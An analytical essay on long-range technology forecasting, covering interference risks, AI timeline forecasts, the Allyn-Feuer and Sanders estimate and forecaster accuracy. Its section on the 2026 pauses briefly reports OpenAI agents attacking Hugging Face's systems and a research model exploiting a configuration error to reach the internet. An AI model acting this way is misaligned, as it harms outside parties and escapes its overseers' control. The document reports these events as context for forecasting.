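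A forecaster who assumed that nothing would interfere would therefore have published the right probability, even though interference would come before arrival in 29% of cases. This match depends on the exact assumptions. If crash programmes only double the rate, the probability is 48%. If three-quarters of the disturbances end the work and one-quarter triple the rate, it is 45%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured how often outside events speed technologies up compared with how often they stop them.

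### What history says about the rate

Historical records give estimates of how often wars, economic collapses and pandemics happen, but they are less informative about how these events affect a technology.

Researchers usually measure wars by deaths, a rough stand-in for whether great powers were fighting each other. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) puts the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century, or about one every 161 years. Other estimates depend heavily on the definition of a large war. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), wars with at least 10 million casualties have come every 136 years on average. Scaling past casualties up to today's population, which makes a medieval war count for more, shortens the interval to 52 years and raises the yearly risk from 0.7% to 1.9%.

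There has been no war on the scale of the Second World War since 1945, but that is too short a period to show whether the risk has fallen, as some people believe. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) gives an average wait of 93 years between wars with more than 5 million casualties. At that rate, a given sixty-year period would pass without one slightly more than half the time. In the 2019 study's simulations, which held the risk constant, a stretch as quiet as 1940–2003 had a 62% chance of occurring. Neither result shows that the risk has stayed the same.

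Economic collapses are much more common, so their rate is better known. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) collected long records of output for 36 countries and of consumer spending for 24. They found 152 falls of at least 10% in output and 95 in spending. This gives a country about a 3.5% chance of entering such a crisis each year. The average crisis lasted three and a half years.

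In a later study, summarised by CEPR, a network of economists, Barro, Ursúa and two colleagues used a different method. They estimated that a country has a 1.7% chance of entering a disaster each year and that disasters last six and a half years on average. Disasters are rarer but longer than in the first estimate, and under both estimates a country spends roughly a tenth of its years in disaster. If each disaster halted all work on the technology for as long as it lasted, the 50% would fall to 46% under the first estimate and 47% under the second.

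Even that is probably too harsh, because a fall in consumer spending doesn't always mean a fall in research. *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the 2008 study, notes that British output rose during both world wars while consumer spending fell sharply. The difference was mainly military spending, some of which pays for new technology.

Estimates for pandemics vary more. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 to estimate that, at the present rate of new outbreaks, an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–20 would come once in 400 years, a risk of 0.25% a year. An insurance-industry model cited in *Pandemic risk* gives an annual risk of 0.5% to 1% for an influenza outbreak on that scale, two to four times as high.

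How often we should expect an event like COVID-19 depends heavily on how we define it. Marani and colleagues expect an event as deadly as COVID-19 was every 59 years. They estimate that it might have killed up to eight times as many people if governments had not restricted contact, and they expect an event that severe every 209 years. They also warn that the risk of extreme epidemics could triple in the coming decades as environmental change brings people into contact with new diseases. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19.

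The next table uses these rates to show how the 50% would change under two extreme assumptions. The first is that every event of the given kind ends the work for good, and the second is that each event halts the work only until the event is over.

| Event | Chance a year | Ends the work for good | Halts the work while it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| War as deadly as the Second World War, lasting six years | 0.6% | 47% | 49% |
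| Economic crisis in one country, lasting three and a half years | 3.5% | 35% | 46% |
| Pandemic on the scale of 1918, lasting three years | 0.25% to 1% | 49% to 45% | 50% to 49% |

For each kind of event, we know the frequency better than we know which column to use. This difference is largest for economic crises, whose frequency is the best established. Very few technologies can have ended for good because of one country's recession, so the 35% is not a serious estimate, but we cannot rule it out from the records of output and spending.

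The rates also cannot simply be added together, because adding the risk of war to the risk of an economic crisis would count some years twice. The main economic disasters in Barro and Ursúa's data were the two world wars, the Great Depression, later crises in Latin America and Asia, and possibly the 1918 influenza.

A lasting ban is the kind of interference that would change the forecast most, but there seems to be no comparable record of technologies that governments banned for good. Even a careful count would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a historian followed 20 technologies for 50 years each and found no lasting worldwide ban. If the true rate of such bans were 0.3% a year for each technology, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none.

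A rate of 0.3% would lower the 50% only to 48%, so such a count would be reassuring for an ordinary technology. It would be much less so for one that frightens people, because governments would never have had a reason to act against most of the 20. The forecaster would have to choose a smaller group of alarming technologies, and that choice could easily change the estimated rate by a factor of ten, so any value of h for lasting bans is currently a guess.

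All these corrections are appropriate if the 50% estimate came from engineers who imagined undisturbed work. An estimate based on how long past technologies took already includes the effects of some wars and recessions, so correcting for them again would make the probability too low.

### Long horizons and shared shocks

The same yearly risk of interference lowers the probability more when the forecast covers a longer period. The next table starts with three technologies that, if nothing interferes, have a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 25 and 50 years respectively.

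| Interference | 50% within 10 years | 50% within 25 years | 50% within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop, 0.1% a year | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Permanent stop, 1% a year | 48% | 45% | 40% |
| Permanent stop, 3% a year | 44% | 37% | 28% |
| Five-year halt, 3% a year | 46% | 45% | 45% |

The risk of a permanent stop lowers the probability more as the horizon lengthens, but the risk of five-year halts does not. Halts take up about the same share of a long period as of a short one, whereas a permanent stop removes all the later years in which the technology could have arrived. For a forecast ten years ahead, assuming that nothing interferes usually matters less than uncertainty about the engineering. Over fifty years, a 3% annual risk of a permanent stop removes nearly half the probability.

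The risk of interference lowers confident forecasts more than uncertain ones. If a technology has a 90% chance of arriving within 25 years without interference, a 1% yearly risk that something permanently stops its development lowers that chance to 83%, and a 3% risk lowers it to 72%. A forecaster who judges the engineering very well could therefore look badly overconfident because all their 90% forecasts left out the same risk.

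The number of places where the work can continue matters as much as the horizon. Suppose three countries are developing the technology, each has a 3% chance a year of banning it permanently, and the work continues at full speed as long as at least one country allows it. If the three governments decide independently, the chance of arrival within 25 years is 48%, barely below the original 50%. If they always act together, because of a treaty or because the same event alarms them all, the chance falls to 37%.

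Economic disasters show that shocks often arrive together. If three countries were each in trouble one year in ten, independently, all three would be in trouble at once one year in a thousand. If their troubles always coincided, it would be one year in ten. According to CEPR, the two world wars and the Great Depression were clearly global disasters, so the actual frequency lies somewhere between these figures. Treating one country's risk as the risk for the whole world will therefore overstate the danger, but multiplying three national risks as if they were independent may understate it by a factor of up to a hundred.

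## What do forecasts of advanced AI assume about interference?

Before correcting a forecast for interference, a reader has to know whether the forecaster has already allowed for it. Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence are now among the most numerous long-range technology forecasts, and the people who make them treat disruption very differently. Some assume in writing that there will be none, and some never mention it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave each kind of disruption its own probability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the kinds of work people do.)

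### The wording of the questions

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), using almost the same questions as in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 1,714 answers to this question combine into a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

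This is a conditional forecast with a vague condition. A world war would clearly violate it, but a law against training large AI models might not, because the rest of science would carry on. The condition excludes only negative disruption, so a respondent could still allow for a crash programme that speeds up AI research.

In her 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, based on the computation required, progress in algorithms, the price of hardware and people's willingness to spend. The model has no separate term for war or regulation, so they affect the forecast only if they change one of those inputs. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it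 to about 2040.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, hosts a question on when the first general AI system will pass a fixed list of tests. The question has no condition about disruption, so anyone who expects a war to delay the work should give a later date. In July 2026 the median answer was October 2032. It's hard to know whether users allow for disasters. A disaster bad enough to end AI research might also end Metaculus, so forecasters who care about their scores have little reason to account for it.

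*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates exclude futures in which war, law or technical difficulty prevents AGI until 2100. Including those futures, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

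Some of the panel's other results are not probabilities of events. The average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, according to a corrected result quoted in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on an online forum. An expert could be sure that progress will be slower and still expect about a quarter of the panel to disagree.

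| Forecast | What it is about | What it assumes about disruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major negative disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | Affordable computation for training a transformative system | No separate allowance | Median about 2050, later about 2040 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First AI system to pass a list of tests | No condition stated | Median October 2032 |
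| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Arrival before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI doing nearly all valuable work at human cost, at scale | A probability for each kind | 0.4% by 2043, 41% by 2100 |

No two rows describe the same event under the same condition, so the dates can't be ranked from optimistic to pessimistic. Metaculus users gave a date fifteen years earlier than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but they answered three years later and about an easier test. Removing the survey's condition would probably widen the gap, because most of the disruption that condition excludes would delay AI.

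### A price for each kind of disruption

Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote their essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted the contest's definition of AGI strictly, requiring that AI be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and that people be using it on a large scale. They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the probability of each one given those before it, and multiplied the results. They also made a rougher estimate for 2100.

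| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Invent a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| Cut running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| Avoid derailment by human regulation | 70% | 90% |
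| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The first five steps are technical, and the other five concern interference. For 2043, the two groups multiply to:

technical steps: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.0106

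interference: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377

The technical steps lower the probability by a factor of 94, and interference lowers it by a further factor of 2.7. The forecast would still be only about 1% if nothing could interfere, compared with 38% if the technology were certain to work. The essay's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the technical steps, even though its estimate of interference is high. A 62% chance of derailment over twenty years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 4.8% a year.

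Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied mainly on other forecasters to estimate the risk of war. Six superforecasters had given a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which compounds to 36% over fifteen. Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019, so even a bloodless invasion could set AI back by years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought that countries would be more likely to attack if they saw a rival getting close to AGI. They settled on a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment.

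They based their estimate of the risk of a depression on the Great Depression, which they counted as the only one in about 200 years of US history that slowed technology. Patent applications fell by more than 40%. One such depression in 200 years suggests a yearly risk of 0.5%, or a 10% chance of another within twenty years, and they assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. Barro and Ursúa found a yearly rate of economic crises seven times as high, but they counted much milder ones.

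The 70% for regulation has the least evidence. The essay lists technologies that societies have held back, including biological weapons, nuclear power, human cloning and heritable changes to human genes, but it doesn't calculate a rate from them and calls the 70% a guess. It also guesses a 10% chance that early AGI systems would slow progress, either by warning people of the danger or by acting for reasons of their own.

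Most of the interference they considered would delay AGI without ending it. That is why the chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% for 2043 to 72% for 2100, even though there is much more time for something to go wrong. A war that delays AGI by ten years could make a forecast for 2043 wrong but would matter much less to one for 2100.

The 38% also can't serve as a general discount on other AI forecasts, for example by cutting the AI Impacts survey's 50% chance by 2047 to 19%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if AGI came by 2043, it would most likely come in the last five years, when even a short delay could push it past 2043. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of the risks of derailment.

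### Is the multiplication fair?

The essay concedes that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening would be 11%. The essay cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to have a better than even chance at the sixth.

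Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they avoided this mistake by making each estimate conditional on earlier successes. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's. They also note that the method can produce high numbers, such as their 41% for 2100, but this doesn't show that the estimates for 2043 are right. The 41% comes from removing one step and raising others, such as chip production, to near certainty.

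Critics also objected that success does not require every part to go well, because excellent algorithms could make up for disappointing hardware. Suppose a project has five independent parts, each equally likely to turn out better or worse than expected by any given amount. The project as a whole will do better than expected half the time, but all five parts will do so only one time in 32.

Conditional probabilities don't fully answer this objection, because they correct for steps that tend to succeed together but leave out cases in which one part fails and another compensates. The essay allows for some compensation within the step on running costs, which combines a range of software needs with a range of hardware improvements, but it allows less between steps.

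The technical steps may also double count the risk that AGI needs a lot of computation. AGI is more likely to run for under $25 an hour if it needs little computation, yet the estimate for chips and power gives equal weight to seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to over a billion. If low running costs ruled out the three highest levels, the chance of producing enough chips and power would rise from 46% to 79%, and the final probability from 0.4% to 0.7%. The correction may be smaller, since training a system could take far more chips than running it.

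Some interference may also be counted twice. The essay treats rival countries both as a reason for deliberate slowing and as a cause of war, and a pandemic can cause a depression. But the possible error is small, because the total would still be below 0.5% if pandemics and depressions derailed AGI only when a war had already done so.

Another objection is that the list puts war and regulation after the technical work, though they could come at any time. The steps can go in any order, provided each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose there is a 70% chance of avoiding war, and factories produce enough chips in 46% of futures without a war and 10% of those with one. Then the chance of both peace and enough chips is 0.70 × 0.46, or 32%.

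If chips came first, the calculation would start with the 35% chance of producing enough of them, with or without a war. The chance of no war, given enough chips, is then 91%, and multiplying the two again gives 32%. Multiplying 35% by the original 70% chance of no war would give only 25%, because it would count the damage from war twice.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge in a footnote that another order might sometimes make more sense, and use chips and derailment as their example. Their total is consistent if the technical estimates describe a world without interference, in which case 1.06% is their no-interference forecast and 0.4% is their unconditional one. If the technical estimates already include the effects of war and regulation, the chances of avoiding derailment should be much closer to 100%.

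### Which estimates look too low now?

Progress since 2023 has cast doubt on several of the technical estimates, especially the 16% for running costs. The essay estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than human brains. If AGI needed as much computation as a brain, an hour of human-level work would have cost around $2.5 million. The authors were very unsure how much computation AGI would need, and gave a 20% chance that the true requirement was more than 10,000 times higher or lower.

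According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by April 2026 AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Programmers already use AI agents every day, which they could hardly do if an hour's work cost millions of dollars. So software work, at least, seems to need much less computation than a brain performs, which also makes the 60% for algorithms look low.

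The 40% estimate for learning is harder to judge. The essay argued that people learn many skills through years of practice, with each attempt building on the last, and that AI would need a faster way to learn. Software is unusually easy to practise because a computer can run the code and check the result. AI's success at software is therefore weaker evidence about jobs that involve people or physical objects, and even weaker evidence about the 60% estimate for robots.

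The 46% on chips and power rested partly on the argument that a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion for such a speculative project. In November 2026 Anthropic, another leading AI developer, raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But chip factories still take years to build, however much money a company raises.

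The essay invites readers to substitute their own numbers. Someone impressed by recent progress might choose 95%, 80%, 60%, 60% and 70% for the five technical steps, which multiply to 19%. Keeping the original estimates for interference lowers that to 7%. Interference then removes 12 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original forecast, so the estimates for war and regulation matter much more to someone who is optimistic about the technology.

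### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to interrupt their own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests.

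Company leaders also called for slower progress. The four biggest AI developers endorsed it within nine hours on a Saturday in September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive argued that risk prevention needed time to catch up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Later that month, several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

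That second essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next major model. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was not a response to any security incident.

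Some of this may not count as interference. Like the licensing freeze after Three Mile Island, OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of the technology itself, though the company made the decision rather than a regulator. Anthropic's delay is closer to interference because the company could have gone ahead. Neither decision would count as a "major negative disruption" to science, so the condition in the AI Impacts survey still held.

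A pause may delay progress by much less than the length of the pause. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has a model that estimates how long a given policy would delay particular milestones. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the model's results, along with estimates for a longer waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose on all leading developers.

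| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| A 60–90 day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work |

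The six-week delay has little effect in the model because other research continues in the meantime. UA.News reports that Amodei also expected smaller-scale research to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it would apply each time a better model could have sped up the research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

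These delays are tiny compared with the horizons of most forecasts in the first table. Six weeks is about 0.5% of the time from 2026 to 2047, and five months is 2%. Five months would matter more to a forecast for October 2032, since it is about 7% of the time remaining. Frequent pauses could add up. If all AI work stopped for six weeks every year, the total delay over twenty years would be 2.3 years. If each pause caused a delay of only three days, as in the model, the total would be two months.

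Outsiders can't easily check how long Anthropic's delay was. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule or will see when pretraining begins. The blogger accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. The delay did not stop Anthropic from releasing new models to customers on 9 November.

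These events fit the essay's prediction that people would become more cautious as AI became more powerful, but they are almost no evidence about whether regulation will derail AI. The essay's 30% chance of derailment over twenty years is about 1.8% a year, so even if that estimate is right, any single year would probably pass without one. This year's pauses were also short and voluntary, so they can't show whether a long, compulsory pause is likely in the next twenty years.

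The longer waiting period would be stronger interference because it would be compulsory, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions and an approaching shift in the balance of power in Washington. A forecaster who took the mild pauses of 2026 as typical might therefore underestimate the risk of a longer delay.

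How long a delay could last depends partly on whether countries act together. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations with China for an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to keep its lead.

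## Can early results show which long-range forecasts to trust?

Few people who need a forecast for 2047 or 2100 can wait to find out whether it is right. But many long-range forecasters have also answered questions that came due within a few years, and a judge can score those answers now. Someone who did well on the short-range questions would seem a better guide to 2050 than someone who did badly.

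Early results can show which long-range forecasts to trust only if forecasters who are more accurate on near-term questions also tend to be more accurate on long-term ones. If the correlation between the two is 0.2, a forecaster who is two standard deviations better than average on near-term questions should be about 0.4 standard deviations better than average on long-term ones. If the correlation is zero, choosing forecasters by their near-term accuracy is no better than choosing them at random.

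There is little data on whether early results show which long-range forecasts to trust. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites Muehlhauser's review, according to which nobody knows whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. In the 25-year study of world politics, the proliferation experts led at 5 years and still led at 25, but only three countries acquired nuclear weapons in that time.

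A tournament that Metaculus began in 2022 may eventually provide more data. Forecasters predicted the values of 30 measures, such as the cost of sequencing a human genome and the number of nuclear warheads, for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The organisers offered $8,000 each for accuracy on the one-year and three-year questions. For the three later dates, they offered $4,000 in prizes for comments and nothing for accuracy. If the same people forecast 2052 less accurately than 2025, the reason may be that they had no financial incentive to be accurate.

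### A tournament about the next century

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. They answered 172 questions about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change, AI and related subjects. Some questions were due to resolve in 2024 and others as late as 2100. Participants also wrote their reasons and could earn money by persuading one another.

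In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Four months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme answers to the distant questions but not to the near ones. That pattern could also arise without such bias, since someone who expects a disaster in 2060 need not expect anything unusual in 2024.

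Recruitment and dropout may also explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction is a common worry, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The extinction figures may also depend on how the question is asked. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, conceded in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

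### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Several of the questions concerned AI, and the institute highlighted four. Three were about benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

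| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models led to all four. If they count as one outcome with a typical ratio, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. The Olympiad question could also be scored early only because AI succeeded. If AI had failed, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their doubts.

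Unlike AI, climate technology progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Using the AI results to predict faster progress in every technology would have made these forecasts less accurate.

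Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant could not beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the present trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat "nothing changes", but it did not beat "the present trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Good scores on such questions may partly reflect a tendency to expect little change, which is of doubtful use in judging when a new technology will arrive.

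The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about 2100. The correlations between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Good near-term forecasters therefore disagree about 2100 as much as everyone else does, so relying on the best of them would hardly change the estimate. Near-term accuracy may still be related to long-term accuracy, which nobody will know for decades.

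A survey of 421 people interested in AI gave a similar result. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the respondents' predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was a score of 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Predictions were further off for a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% achieved) and for the combined yearly revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion predicted, $30.4 billion achieved).

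Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They had predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expected AGI in about 2031. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real progress. Both could predict every score correctly for years without settling their disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

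### When the experts' dates move

The AI Impacts surveys, which go back to 2016, also ask about narrower milestones, many of which are now due or past. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two examples from mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay and from answering easily searchable questions better than an expert.

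In the 2016 survey, the median date for high-school essays was 2026. Under the 30% rule that Fye and Mullins used, that forecast would succeed if AI reached the milestone between 2023 and 2029. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so whether the forecast succeeded depends on which one a judge thinks was first to write a good enough essay.

If forecasts are well calibrated, half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates, so one early arrival isn't evidence of bad calibration. Two examples that surprised people are a biased sample, so a fair score would cover every milestone on the list, including the dull ones and those that are overdue.

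Forecasting contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, provide some evidence that isn't selected in this way. From 2021 he asked forecasters to predict scores on MATH and other benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the forecasts of both AI experts and superforecasters were far too low. The superforecasters missed by the widest margin and, unlike the machine-learning researchers, had not improved by the second year. Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, reports that experts underestimated progress more than the professional forecasters did. The contests covered so few benchmarks that neither ranking would be reliable.

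The surveys' main forecast, the date by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, has moved as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes an AI Impacts median of 2061, apparently from the 2016 survey. The date had barely changed by the 2022 survey, when it was 2060, but in the 2023 survey it was thirteen years earlier, at 2047.

A jump like this is a sign of error. Respondents with one more year of news gave a much earlier date, which suggests that the previous respondents had given too little weight to rapid progress. But the jump doesn't show which forecast is more accurate, because it only compares one opinion with another. If the machines arrive in 2062, the older forecast will have been closer. For the same reason, the close agreement between the 2061 and 2060 forecasts wasn't evidence that they were accurate.

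Good forecasters also change their minds. As long as nobody can predict which way they will revise next, the squares of their revisions add up, on average, to the squared error of the forecast they started with:

expected sum of squared revisions = p(1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that the 2022 respondents gave a 40% chance of arrival by 2047, and the 2023 respondents gave 50%. The squared revision is then 0.01. For a starting probability p of 40%, the expected total of squared revisions is p(1 − p) = 0.24, or about 0.01 for each of the 25 years. A large shift in the forecast arrival date may therefore reflect a change in probability of ordinary size.

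A forecaster's median date can move even when the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. Someone who thinks a technology has the same chance of arriving every year, and a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years, will keep saying "25 years from now" until it arrives, so their median date moves a year later every year.

### A scenario graded by its authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over computer programming and then rapidly surpasses people during 2027. Early the next year, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast progress had been on each numerical prediction compared with the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

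Some predictions did much better than others. The scenario predicted that the best score on a programming benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The 65% figure depends on several choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged the predictions within each category before combining the category averages. A plain average of all fifteen would have been 75%, and the median 84%. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the authors' model, but 0.66 times as fast as their published curve, which contained an error. An outside judge would probably have used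 the published curve. The authors disclosed these choices, and they gave themselves lower marks than many forecasters who grade their own predictions.

They then used the 65% to adjust the later dates. The 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32 at the slower pace, so the takeover of programming would begin in late 2027. The final stage would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the whole period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

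This adjustment assumes that the early years are representative of the later ones. The most disputed forecast in AI 2027 is that AI will greatly speed up its own development, and most of that speedup was still to come. The authors doubted that anyone could be very confident, even at the end of 2026, about whether the rapid phase would begin in 2027.

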